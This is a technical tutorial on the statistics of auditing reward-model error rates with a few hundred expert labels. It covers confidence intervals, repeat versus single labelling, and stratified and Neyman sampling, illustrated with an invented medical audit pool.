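# Statistical design for auditing reward models with a small budget of expert labels

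## Reward-model error and how precisely a small expert sample measures it

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's outputs, and the scores are meant to reflect how good people would judge those outputs to be. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to produce answers that score higher, and after training to choose among candidate answers. They use reward models in place of human judges because no person could read millions of outputs. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes a known weakness of this substitution. When a language model trains against a fixed reward model, its score keeps rising, but its quality by human judgment improves for a while and then often starts to fall.

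An audit of a reward model measures how often the model disagrees with the people whose judgment should count. For medical advice or legal drafting, those people are doctors and lawyers, and an auditor may be able to pay them to label only a few hundred of many thousands of outputs. The auditor then has to decide which outputs the experts should see and how to use their labels to estimate an error rate with a valid margin of error. The simplest design is a random sample, and its precision is the baseline for judging more complex designs.

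### Scores, response pairs and labels

Most data about reward models come as response pairs: two answers to the same prompt, of which the reward model and a human judge each prefer one. The usual link between preferences and numerical scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It reads the difference between two scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ as a probability:

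$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73% and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Only the gap affects the probability, so a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself. Developers train the reward model to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. The probability therefore describes the preferences of the people who made those choices. If they were crowd workers who preferred confident prose, the reward model may put 95% on an answer that a cardiologist would reject, so its probabilities can't be used to establish how often it is wrong.

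An expert label is a domain expert's verdict on an item. It is costly and serves as the audit's reference standard. A cheap label is a verdict from a language-model judge (a language model instructed to compare the two answers), a lay rater or another automatic score, and every item can have one. The audit pool is the full set of items that the audit's conclusion will cover. The error rate is the share of response pairs in the pool where the expert prefers the answer the reward model ranked lower.

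*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, contains 5,211 response pairs for testing reward models that handle both images and text. Some of the material came from college-level exams in 30 subjects, and the team worked with the labelling company Surge AI to recruit specialists in each subject, offering $250 an hour. Three people judged every item that needed human labels. In pilot rounds, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time. The team then told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions and ignore ambiguous details, and unanimity rose to 75%. For judgments of which answer was better, the rate of non-disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. These rates are in line with the 60 to 75% that Coste and colleagues give as typical agreement among human annotators in RLHF.

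If an expert charges 250 dollars an hour and takes ten minutes per pair, 200 verdicts cost about 8,300 dollars and 10,000 cost about 417,000 dollars. Collecting three verdicts per pair would triple both costs. Real projects can cost more. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite an estimated cost of around 2 million dollars for CUAD, a set of 510 contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed.

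### An invented audit pool

In an invented example, a company has a reward model for medical answers and an audit pool of 10,000 response pairs, and it can pay for 200 expert labels. A language-model judge has already compared the answers in every pair. It disagrees with the reward model on 2,000 pairs and agrees on 8,000. Every method from here on uses the same pool and budget.

| Part of the pool | Pairs | True error rate | Errors |
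|---|---|---|---|
| Judge disagrees with reward model | 2,000 | 55% | 1,100 |
| Judge agrees with reward model | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 15% | 1,500 |

The auditor knows the number of pairs in each part because the judge has labeled every pair. An auditor never sees the values in the last two columns, which are included here so that each method's estimate can be compared with the truth. In this example, the judge is wrong on 45% of the pairs where it disagrees with the reward model, and both are wrong on 5% of the pairs where they agree. The judge therefore makes 1,300 errors, an error rate of 13%, which is slightly lower than the reward model's.

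### Choosing the target quantity

Fifteen per cent is the answer to one question about this pool, but other questions have different answers, and some need a different sample. The auditor therefore has to define exactly what number the audit will estimate, called the target quantity or estimand, before drawing the sample.

The average error on the fixed pool is the easiest quantity to estimate. It is a fraction, 1,500 out of 10,000, and an auditor with unlimited money could find it exactly by labelling everything. The error rate on future data is harder to estimate. The pool is only a sample of the kind of pairs the reward model will meet next month, so even 10,000 expert labels would leave an uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points (one standard error, a term defined below). That figure assumes that next month's prompts resemble this month's, which an auditor cannot check from the sample.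 If new users arrive or the language model changes, even a perfectly executed audit of the old pool may not reflect the error rate on new data.

Filtering also changes the target, though less visibly. Yasunaga and colleagues dropped general-preference pairs on which their three annotators all differed or the majority saw a tie. That is reasonable for a benchmark that needs clear right answers. But the best models they tested, which dated from late 2024, therefore reached their 72% accuracy on comparatively clear cases, and a company whose users mostly ask unclear questions should expect lower accuracy.

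A plain error rate ignores severity, so an error over a clumsy sentence counts as much as one over a lethal dose. Suppose 30 of the 1,500 errors are dangerous and the company gives each a weight of 100, against 1 for the rest. The dangerous errors then account for 3,000 of the weighted total of 4,470, but a random sample of 200 pairs contains only 0.6 of them on average. The true average weighted error is 0.447 per pair, and an estimate from such a sample would typically miss it by about 0.39, so 200 random labels can barely measure the severity-weighted error rate, although they measure the plain one tolerably well.

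Some audits instead report rank correlation, which measures how closely the reward model's ordering of many outputs matches the experts' ordering. One common version, Kendall's tau, equals one minus twice the share of pairs that the two orderings rank differently, so an error rate of 15% over all possible pairs, without ties, corresponds to a tau of 0.70. The correlation depends heavily on which outputs the auditor includes. A pool that mixes excellent and dreadful answers gives a high correlation because they are easy to tell apart. The correlation also depends on the level of aggregation. In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) studied ROUGE-L, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference answer. It tracked human judgment well across question-answering systems, but its correlation with human judgment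 across the individual answers of one system was only 0.31.

Training puts the most weight on the reward model's error among the outputs it ranks top. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user receives only the one with the highest score. If n = 16, a random sample of 200 outputs from such groups contains only about 12 that ranked top in their group. If experts rejected 3 of those 12, the 95% interval for the rejection rate (by Wilson's method, explained below) would run from 9% to 53%. A general audit therefore gives only an imprecise estimate of the error among selected outputs, and an auditor who cares about those outputs should sample from them directly.

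A good average correlation cannot make up for this, as Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) show in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They describe selection as a gradual shift of weight toward high-scoring items and measure the shift by $d$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new weights and the old. For gentle selection, human-rated quality changes by about $A\sqrt{d}+Bd$. The coefficient $A$ depends on the ordinary covariance between score and human rating, while $B$ depends on the quality of items whose scores are far from average. When $B$ is negative, the gain begins to level off. Two reward models can have the same correlation with experts but different values of $B$. The method forecasts the gain curve from repeated human ratings, but Choi and colleagues check it only up to $d = 0.10$. By the standard formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which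 Coste and colleagues use, $d$ is already 0.19 for best-of-2 and 1.84 for best-of-16. Selection that strong seems to require expert labels on the selected outputs themselves.

From here on the target is the average error on the fixed pool, 15% in the example.

### What 200 random labels buy

In a simple random sample, every set of 200 pairs has the same chance of going to the experts. The estimate is the share of errors among the 200. One draw might contain 26 errors (13%) and another 35 (17.5%). The terms for judging an estimate describe how it would behave over many such draws.

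Bias is the gap between the average of the estimates over repeated draws and the true value. For a simple random sample it is zero: the average is 15%. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. For a share $p$ and $n$ labels,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

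which is 2.5 percentage points. A small correction applies because the sample uses up 2% of the pool, but it lowers the figure by only about 1% of itself. The size of the pool hardly matters otherwise. Two hundred labels measure a pool of a million pairs almost as well as a pool of 10,000. Precision does grow slowly with the budget, because of the square root: halving the standard error takes 800 labels.

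Suppose the auditor skips the experts and treats the judge's verdicts as true. The judge disagrees with the reward model on 2,000 of 10,000 pairs, so the estimated error rate is 20%. This estimate has no sampling variance, because the judge has labelled every pair, but it has a bias of 5 points that further judging would not reduce. Mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth, captures both problems because it equals variance plus squared bias. It is 25 squared points for the judge's estimate and about 6.4 for the expert sample, so 200 expert labels give a more accurate estimate here than 10,000 labels from the judge. With a bias of only 2 points, the judge's estimate would have been more accurate, because its mean squared error would have been 4 squared points.

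Coverage is how often, over repeated samples, a confidence interval contains the true value. For a 95% interval, it should be 95%. If the auditor treated the 10,000 cheap labels as expert labels, the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points and the interval would run from 19.2% to 20.8%. This interval would be narrow but would miss the true value. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on raw judge scores. Researchers usually defend the practice by showing that the judge agrees closely with human raters, but in Arawjo's simulations close agreement did not prevent false findings. For many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest where agreement was "almost perfect".

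### Intervals for small counts

The textbook 95% interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed error rate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. With 30 errors in 200 labels, the interval runs from 10.1% to 19.9%. It works well enough at an error rate of 15%, where its actual coverage with 200 labels is about 94%.

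The Wald interval does badly when errors are few. If a reward model's true error rate is 1%, there is a 13% chance that the 200 labels contain no errors. The estimated standard error is then zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, wrongly implying that the error rate is known exactly. With two errors, the interval runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, although a negative error rate is impossible. The Wald interval's coverage at this true rate is about 87%. Coverage also suffers more generally in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 evaluation datasets of 3 to 100 items, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and checked how often each kind of interval contained the truth. At 100 items, the nominal 95% Wald interval covered 92.5%. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data repeatedly, also fell short, and Arawjo warns against them for samples below 100. Brown,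 Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, called the Wald interval's coverage "chaotic" and found that the usual textbook rules for when it is safe to use are unreliable.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, repairs the fault by changing which standard error goes into the calculation. The Wald interval uses the standard error at the observed share. Wilson's method goes through the possible true rates $\theta$ and keeps each one for which the observed share $\hat\theta$ lies within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated at $\theta$ itself. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives, with $z = 1.96$,

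$$\frac{\hat\theta + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}$$

The interval's centre moves a little toward one half, and its width stays above zero even when the sample contains no errors. The interval is 10.7% to 20.6% for 30 errors in 200 labels, and 0.3% to 3.6% for 2 errors in 200. At a true error rate of 1%, coverage is back to about 95%.

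The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit is the error rate at which 30 or more errors would occur in only 2.5% of samples, and its upper limit is the rate at which 30 or fewer would. This guarantees coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate, but it makes the interval wider. In the example it runs from about 10.3% to 20.7%, which is half a percentage point wider than Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues find it too conservative in practice and recommend Wilson's interval or a simple Bayesian one. For small samples, Brown and colleagues also favour Wilson's interval or the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian. An auditor who must promise a regulator that coverage never drops below 95% still has a reason to use Clopper-Pearson.

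All of these formulas assume that the 200 labels are independent draws, which is true if the auditor chooses single pairs at random from the pool. If the auditor instead picks 20 patient cases and takes ten pairs from each, and errors cluster by case, the sample holds closer to 20 independent labels' worth of information than 200, and the intervals above will be too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered data and found that at small sample sizes, even the Wald interval with a standard correction for clusters missed its nominal coverage. Only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters explicitly had the correct coverage throughout.

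### Failures too rare to meet

Suppose the experts find no errors in 200 labels. If the true error rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$, which equals 5% when $p$ = 1.49%. The rule of three approximates this rate as 3 divided by the number of labels, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it for samples above 30. The paper was addressed to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications.

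So an audit that finds no errors in 200 pairs is still consistent with an error rate as high as 1.5%, or 150 wrong pairs in the pool of 10,000. The rule gives a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk on the upper side. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval assigns half of that risk to the lower side, which isn't needed here, so its upper limit is 1.8%.

Specific failures are often far rarer. Suppose that in one pair out of 500, the reward model gives the higher score to an answer that overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, so the pool contains 20 such pairs. A random sample of 200 misses all of them with probability $(1-1/500)^{200}$, which is 67%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need about 1,400 labels from this pool, seven times the budget, and measuring the failure rate would take many more.

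No interval formula helps with this, because the information isn't in the sample. Some prior idea of where the dangerous pairs are can help, because it lets experts see more of them than a random draw would supply. This is targeted sampling, and it needs weights to correct the distortion it introduces.

### One expert per pair, or several

Experts disagree, as the figures from *Multimodal RewardBench* showed, and it is tempting to send each pair to three of them and take the majority. Under a fixed budget that leaves 66 pairs instead of 200. Whether the exchange is worthwhile follows from splitting the variance in two, as Chaganty and colleagues do. Imagine asking an unlimited number of experts about each pair and recording the share who would call it an error. The variance of this share from pair to pair is the item variance, $\sigma_f^2$. The spread of verdicts among experts looking at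 the same pair, averaged over pairs, is the annotator variance, $\sigma_a^2$. With one verdict on each of $n$ items the variance of the average is $(\sigma_f^2+\sigma_a^2)/n$. With $k$ experts on each of $m$ pairs, and a total of $B = mk$ labels, it becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_f^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_a^2}{mk} = \frac{k\,\sigma_f^2+\sigma_a^2}{B}$$

The annotator variance shrinks with the total number of labels, however the auditor distributes them, but the item variance shrinks only with the number of different pairs. Raising $k$ at a fixed budget therefore makes the estimate worse whenever pairs differ. If the 15% in the example were an average over experts who sometimes disagree, and the two variances were equal, the standard error would be 2.5 points for 200 pairs with one expert each, 3.1 points for 100 pairs with two, and 3.6 points for 66 pairs with three.

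Item variance and annotator variance can be about equal in practice. When Chaganty and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether answers to questions were correct, the item variance was 0.15 and the annotator variance was 0.14. With those variances, 200 judgments give a standard error of 3.8 percentage points if each answer is judged once and 5.4 if each is judged three times.

Experiments with real ratings mostly support labeling more items over labeling the same items repeatedly. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave consistently more stable results than rating half as many twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested how well a limited number of votes predicts the verdicts of whole panels of annotators. Spreading the votes over more items beat concentrating them in all 15 budget settings, and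 the difference was significant in 14. Repeat votes helped, but with diminishing returns. On one of the datasets, IEMOCAP, the first additional vote on an item cut the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. The paper explicitly limits its conclusion to the datasets and protocol it used, but for averages, the variance formula supports the same conclusion in general.

The advice fails when the target is something other than an average of individual verdicts. Suppose the reference standard is what most experts would say, and each expert independently slips on 10% of pairs. With one label per pair, the measured error rate averages 22% instead of the true 15%, because slips make more of the reward model's correct choices look wrong than wrong choices look correct. Adding more pairs does not reduce this 7-point bias. Taking the majority of three labels per pair lowers the average to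 17%. With 200 labels in all, the mean squared error is 58 squared percentage points for single labels and 25 for majorities of three, so labeling fewer pairs more accurately gives a better estimate here. An auditor should therefore decide whether the standard is the verdict of a typical qualified doctor, which one label per pair estimates without bias, or the settled view of the profession.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated tests of which of two models comes closer to human ratings. More ratings per item made the test more sensitive than more items did when the metric was mean absolute error or a measure that compares whole distributions of ratings, but the reverse was true for a simple count of items won. Even with 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference in mean absolute error required at least 25 raters per item, far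 more than most expert audits can afford.

Cost can also favour repeat labels. If a case file is expensive to prepare but quick to read, a second opinion on it costs less than a first opinion on a new file. With equal item and annotator variance, the second opinion is the better use of the budget once preparation costs more than twice as much as a single verdict. If the pool is so small that the auditor has already labelled every pair, any further labels must be repeats.

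The number of experts in the audit also matters, separately from the number who label each pair. The variance formula assumes that verdicts on different pairs are independent, which Chaganty and colleagues concede is not quite true in practice. If one doctor labels all 200 pairs, that doctor's habits affect every verdict and don't average out. Suppose doctors differ in strictness, so that their personal error rates for the same pool vary by 3 points. The total standard error is then 3.9 points with one doctor and 2.9 with four doctors labelling 50 pairs each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found a similar effect in simulated comparisons of models. When the simulation tracked each rater's behaviour across items, significant results required larger budgets and more raters. On the DICES dataset, the best number of raters rose from 40 to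 100.

In the example, this is a reason to collect one label per pair and divide the 200 pairs at random among several doctors. If the auditor also wants to report how much the doctors agree, a few pairs need a second label. If 20 pairs get one, the 200 labels cover 180 different pairs, and the standard error rises from 2.5 points to at most 2.7.

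## Stratified sampling of the audit pool

A simple random sample of 200 pairs from the example pool contains, on average, 40 pairs on which the judge disagrees with the reward model, but a particular sample may contain 34 or 46. Errors are eleven times as common among these pairs as among the rest, so each extra disagreement in the sample raises the estimated error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. The auditor can avoid this part of the sampling error because the share of disagreements in the pool is known to be exactly one in five before any expert starts work.

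In stratified sampling, the auditor uses that knowledge to divide the pool into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. A stratum's quota is the number of expert labels it receives.

### Choosing the strata

The auditor can define strata using anything known about every pair. The most familiar choice is topic, such as cardiology, drug dosage or paediatrics. *CleanScore* (2026), which deals with audits of AI benchmarks, recommends sampling separately by domain and difficulty. Topics usually come from a classifier. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), the topic model BERTopic reduced variance the most, but Pinterest grouped its search queries with an in-house classifier that was easier to integrate and scale.

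The auditor can also stratify by the difference between the reward model's two scores. If the experts' preferences resemble those in the training data, errors should be concentrated among pairs with small differences, because the model's predicted preference there is close to even. The auditor can instead stratify by whether the reward model agrees with a cheap label. The example pool is divided this way into two strata, agreement and disagreement. If the cheap labels come from a judge that reports probabilities, the auditor can use finer strata.

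Stratification improves precision only to the extent that error rates differ between strata. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) randomly reassigned the automatic scores among the items and rebuilt the strata, and the average estimation error rose to nearly that of sampling without score strata. The best basis for strata is therefore a prediction of how likely each item is to be an error. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) proved that an accurate prediction of this kind is all the auditor needs to draw the strata, and that k-means clustering on the predictions, which groups items with similar values, optimizes the right objective. In their experiments with image classifiers, strata based on the classifier's confidence generally gave more precise estimates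 than strata based on image features, and confidence scores from a stronger model worked better still.

### The stratified mean

Let $W_h$ be the share of the pool that lies in stratum $h$, and $\hat p_h$ the share of errors among the expert labels from that stratum. The stratified mean weights each stratum's result by its share of the pool:

$$\hat p_{\text{str}} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Suppose experts label 100 pairs from each of the two strata and find 53 errors among the disagreement pairs and 6 among the agreement pairs. Weighting each stratum by its share of the pool gives an estimated error rate of 0.2 × 53% + 0.8 × 6% = 15.4%. The raw error rate in the sample, 59 out of 200, is 29.5%. It is higher because disagreement pairs make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the pool.

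The stratified mean is unbiased for any quotas the auditor fixes before seeing the labels. Within a stratum the sample is a simple random one, so over repeated draws $\hat p_h$ averages to the stratum's true error rate $p_h$. The weighted sum $\hat p_{\text{str}}$ therefore averages to $\sum_h W_h p_h$, which is the error rate of the whole pool. Neyman (1934) set out the theory and named a single condition, that the sample must contain units from every stratum. An auditor who sent all 200 labels to the disagreement pairs would learn nothing about the other 80% of the pool, which contains 400 of the 1,500 errors.

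The variance does depend on the quotas. The samples from different strata are independent, so their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p_{\text{str}}) = \sum_h W_h^2\, S_h^2\left(\frac{1}{n_h}-\frac{1}{N_h}\right)$$

Here $n_h$ is the quota, $N_h$ is the number of pairs in the stratum, and $S_h^2$ is the variance of the outcomes within it, which for a yes-or-no outcome is almost exactly $p_h(1-p_h)$. The term $1/N_h$ is a small correction for sampling without replacement from a finite pool, and the figures below ignore it unless noted. To report an interval, the auditor replaces each $S_h^2$ with the sample variance of that stratum's labels.

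### Proportional and Neyman quotas

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the labels as it has of the pool, so $n_h = nW_h$. Substituting this into the formula reduces the variance to $\sum_h W_h S_h^2 / n$, the average variance inside the strata divided by the number of labels. The variance of a simple random sample has a second part, because the variance of the whole pool equals the average variance within strata plus the variance between the strata's error rates. In the example:

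$$\underbrace{0.1275}_{\text{whole pool}} = \underbrace{0.2(0.2475)+0.8(0.0475)}_{\text{within strata: }0.0875} + \underbrace{0.2(0.40)^2+0.8(0.10)^2}_{\text{between strata: }0.04}$$

Sampling the two strata proportionally, with 40 labels from one and 160 from the other, removes the between-strata variance, which is 31% of the total. This reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 2.1 points. A simple random sample would need 291 labels to reach the same precision, so the effective sample size is 291.

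Proportional stratification can sometimes raise the variance. *Why stratification may hurt, & how much* (Klaassen and Lenstra, 2008) examines such cases, some of which persist even under the best possible quotas. The risk is negligible when the strata are large. If both strata in the example had the same error rate, proportional stratification would raise the variance by about 0.01%.

Proportional quotas are usually not the most precise ones. One more label in stratum $h$ reduces the variance by about $W_h^2S_h^2/n_h^2$. With 40 and 160 labels, this reduction is five times as large in the disagreement stratum as in the agreement stratum, so moving a label from the second to the first lowers the total variance. Further moves help until the reduction is the same in every stratum, which happens when $W_hS_h/n_h$ is the same everywhere. The quotas are then proportional to stratum size times standard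 deviation:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_k W_kS_k}$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, although *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history on Statistics Canada's website, notes that Tchuprow had derived it in 1923. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.497 for disagreement and 0.218 for agreement, so the products are 0.0995 and 0.174. The quotas are about 73 and 127, and the standard error is 1.9 points.

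| Quotas (disagreement / agreement) | Standard error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 2.5 points | 200 |
| Proportional: 40 / 160 | 2.1 | 291 |
| Neyman: 73 / 127 | 1.9 | 340 |
| Equal: 100 / 100 | 2.0 | 316 |
| Reversed: 160 / 40 | 2.9 | 155 |

The optimal design still sends 64% of the labels to pairs where the judge and the reward model agree. A disagreement pair has 2.3 times the chance of selection, but there are four times as many agreement pairs, and a small uncertainty about each of them adds up. Most of the labels would go to disagreement pairs only if the error rate among agreement pairs were below about 1.6%. Neyman made a similar argument about a survey of Polish workers, where workers made up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another. He objected to leaving out the second stratum because it could contain as many workers in total as the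 first, and their family conditions might be very different.

### Strata that are too small

Fogliato and colleagues say that forming more strata is likely to increase precision. This holds as long as every stratum still receives a reasonable number of labels. Suppose the auditor in the example also divides the pool into 20 equally large medical topics, with the same proportion of disagreements in each. There are now 40 strata, and proportional quotas give each of the 20 disagreement strata only two labels.

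With only one or two labels per stratum, the estimate of the error rate remains unbiased, but its uncertainty is hard to measure. The variance within a stratum can't be estimated from a single label. With two labels and an error rate of 55%, the observed variance is zero about half the time, when the labels match, and otherwise 0.5, about twice the true value. These errors average out over many strata, but with a few hundred labels the reported interval can still be clearly too narrow or too wide.

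Small quotas can also make the estimate itself worse. Liu and colleagues required at least two labels per stratum in HelpSteer3, a pool of 2,017 human preference judgments. With 100 labels and ten score bins in each of four task groups, 30 of the 40 strata received only two labels. Five bins per group gave a lower mean squared error than ten. The two-label minimum takes labels from larger strata, which moves the quotas away from proportional allocation. For 200 labels, the two strata in the example, or perhaps five to ten bins of a more informative score, seem safer than a fine grid of topics.

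### When the variances are unknown

Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation in each stratum, which depends on the error rates the audit is supposed to find. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can give a larger variance than proportional sampling, and he advised proportional quotas when the auditor has no good information. A small pilot can supply estimates, but they may be badly wrong. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) points out that a group whose pilot outcomes happen not to vary would get no further observations.

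Rough guesses are often good enough. In the example, any quota between 40 and 113 for the disagreement stratum does at least as well as the proportional design. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, which studies compromises between proportional and Neyman quotas, proves that such a flat region exists around the optimum in general. The halfway compromise, with 56 and 144 labels, gives a standard error of 1.97 points, against 1.94 for the exact optimum. Such a compromise limits the loss of precision from a wrong guess and adds little error when the guess is right.

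A judge's own confidence can provide estimates of the missing variances without extra expert labels, but an overconfident judge can produce bad quotas. If a judge gives 90% to the claim that an answer is correct, the implied variance is 0.9 × 0.1, and the average of these values over a stratum suggests how many labels it needs. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, set quotas this way and also use the judge's scores to correct the estimate. As an example of overconfidence, suppose the judge is 99.9% sure of its verdict wherever it agrees with the reward model, and undecided on the disagreement pairs. Its confidence implies a standard deviation of 0.03 in the agreement stratum, where the true value is 0.22. The formula then gives quotas of 160 and 40, the reversed design in the table, and these 200 labels give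 less precision than a simple random sample of 200.

Liu and colleagues observed this failure in real data. They used 19 question-answering systems that had each answered the same 1,000 questions, with human verdicts on whether the cited evidence supported each answer. For each system, they formed ten strata from an automatic score and used 250 labels to compare proportional quotas with confidence-based quotas, which depend on the variance implied by the score. In one system, the scores in the top stratum implied that nearly all the answers were supported, but humans accepted only 77% of them. The confidence-based quotas cut that stratum from 25 labels to 5, which multiplied its contribution to the variance by about six and raised the system's overall mean squared error by 71.7%. In another system, the human verdicts did not vary within any of the five lowest strata, and moving labels out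 of those strata cut the mean squared error by 49.5%. The confidence-based quotas helped 13 of the 19 systems.

A further experiment by Liu and colleagues supports overconfidence as the cause. When they pushed the predicted probabilities toward 0 and 1, the error rose in 26 of 27 configurations (combinations of dataset, target and scorer). Pulling the probabilities toward the middle lowered the error in 20, mostly by bringing the quotas closer to proportional ones. Fogliato and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with image classifiers. On the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset, Neyman allocation gave too few labels to a stratum where the predicted accuracy was near 100% but the actual results varied considerably. In their tests, it was reliably at least as good as simple random sampling only when they used confidence scores from a stronger model and first calibrated them, so that stated probabilities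 matched observed frequencies. Calibration requires additional labels, which an auditor with 200 can hardly spare, so proportional quotas are the better default unless there are past audits of similar material.

### Stratifying after the sample is drawn

If the expert labels already exist, or a judge becomes available only after the experts have finished, the auditor can sort a simple random sample of labeled pairs into strata afterwards. This is called post-stratification. The estimate uses the same formula, with the known pool shares as weights. Suppose a random sample of 200 contains 48 disagreement pairs with 26 errors, and 152 agreement pairs with 8 errors. The raw error rate is 17%. The post-stratified estimate is 0.2 × 54.2% + 0.8 × 5.3%, or about 15%, which is lower because the weights correct for the eight surplus disagreement pairs.

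When strata are applied after sampling, chance sets the number of labels in each stratum. *An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification* (Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu, 1978) splits the variance into a within-strata part comparable to that of proportional allocation and a between-strata part that tends to zero as the sample grows. In the example, the total increase in variance is about 1% by the usual approximation. The standard error is 2.10 points, against 2.09 for proportional quotas fixed in advance, so post-stratification achieves almost all of the proportional design's gain.

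Post-stratification can't recover the gain from Neyman allocation, because the random draw has already fixed how many labels each stratum gets. It also fails more easily with small strata. A random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of missing a stratum that makes up 1% of the pool, which leaves no labels for estimating that stratum's error rate. The auditor must choose the strata without looking at the experts' verdicts, because trying several groupings and reporting the one with the lowest error rate biases the estimate.

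### An audit stratified by confidence

An experiment from October 2026 shows how much the quotas matter at a budget of 200. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) audited the accuracy of language models' answers, not a reward model. Their main test used the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and the confidence the model reported in each answer. According to the answer key, 80.54% of the answers were correct. The researchers sorted the answers into up to five confidence bands, merging any band with fewer than 25 answers into its neighbour. They then simulated audits that revealed only the sampled labels, drawing 5,000 samples for each quota rule at each of five budgets.

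With 200 labels, the root mean squared error was 4.56 percentage points under equal quotas, 2.46 under proportional quotas and 2.41 under Neyman quotas calculated from the true variances. Bias was close to zero for all three. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the squared ratio of two errors estimates the relative number of labels needed for the same accuracy. Proportional quotas would need about 58 labels to match equal quotas with 200, or 71% fewer. These Neyman quotas would need only about 4% fewer labels than proportional quotas.

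Equal quotas are a weak baseline, however, because here they did far worse than not stratifying at all. GPT-5.5's confidence was concentrated in one part of the scale, so equal quotas put most of the labels in bands that held few answers. By the usual formula with the finite-pool correction, a simple random sample of 200 of these answers has a standard error of 2.76 points. Proportional stratification could match that with about 159 labels, or about 20% fewer. In the medical example, equal quotas happen to work well because the smaller stratum is also the more variable one.

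The method works even when a model's confidence is inaccurate. Several of the models tested were strongly overconfident, but the design uses confidence only to sort the answers into bands, and drawing at random within each band protects the estimate from bias. Choi, Kuai and colleagues also use Hoeffding's inequality to derive a guarantee that requires no knowledge of the variances, and show that proportional quotas make it as tight as possible. For the medical example, the guarantee gives a 95% margin of 9.6 points, compared with 4.1 points from the standard error. Few auditors would accept a margin that wide, but the guarantee does not depend on a bell-curve approximation or on variances estimated from a few labels.

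The saving may differ for a reward model. MMLU-Pro has an exact answer key, whereas medical experts make mistakes and disagree. A reward model's score differences may also separate its right choices from its wrong ones better or worse than GPT-5.5's confidence did. In the example, the judge's verdicts separate them well enough that proportional quotas need only 137 labels to match the precision of a simple random sample of 200, a saving of 31%.

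## Disagreement as a guide to where the errors are

Errors in the example are heavily concentrated where the judge disagrees with the reward model. Whether an auditor should send the experts only disagreements depends on whose verdicts conflict and what the audit has to measure.

### Five kinds of disagreement

When a language-model judge and a reward model prefer different answers in a response pair, exactly one of them is wrong by the expert's standard, but the disagreement does not show which. In the example, the 2,000 disagreements contain 1,100 errors by the reward model and 900 by the judge. How well disagreement identifies the reward model's errors depends on how accurately the judge evaluates medical answers.

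A second reward model can replace the judge without changing the arithmetic. It will probably expose fewer errors if both reward models were trained on the same preference data, since a mistake in that data can affect both. It is more useful when a company has to choose between two reward models.

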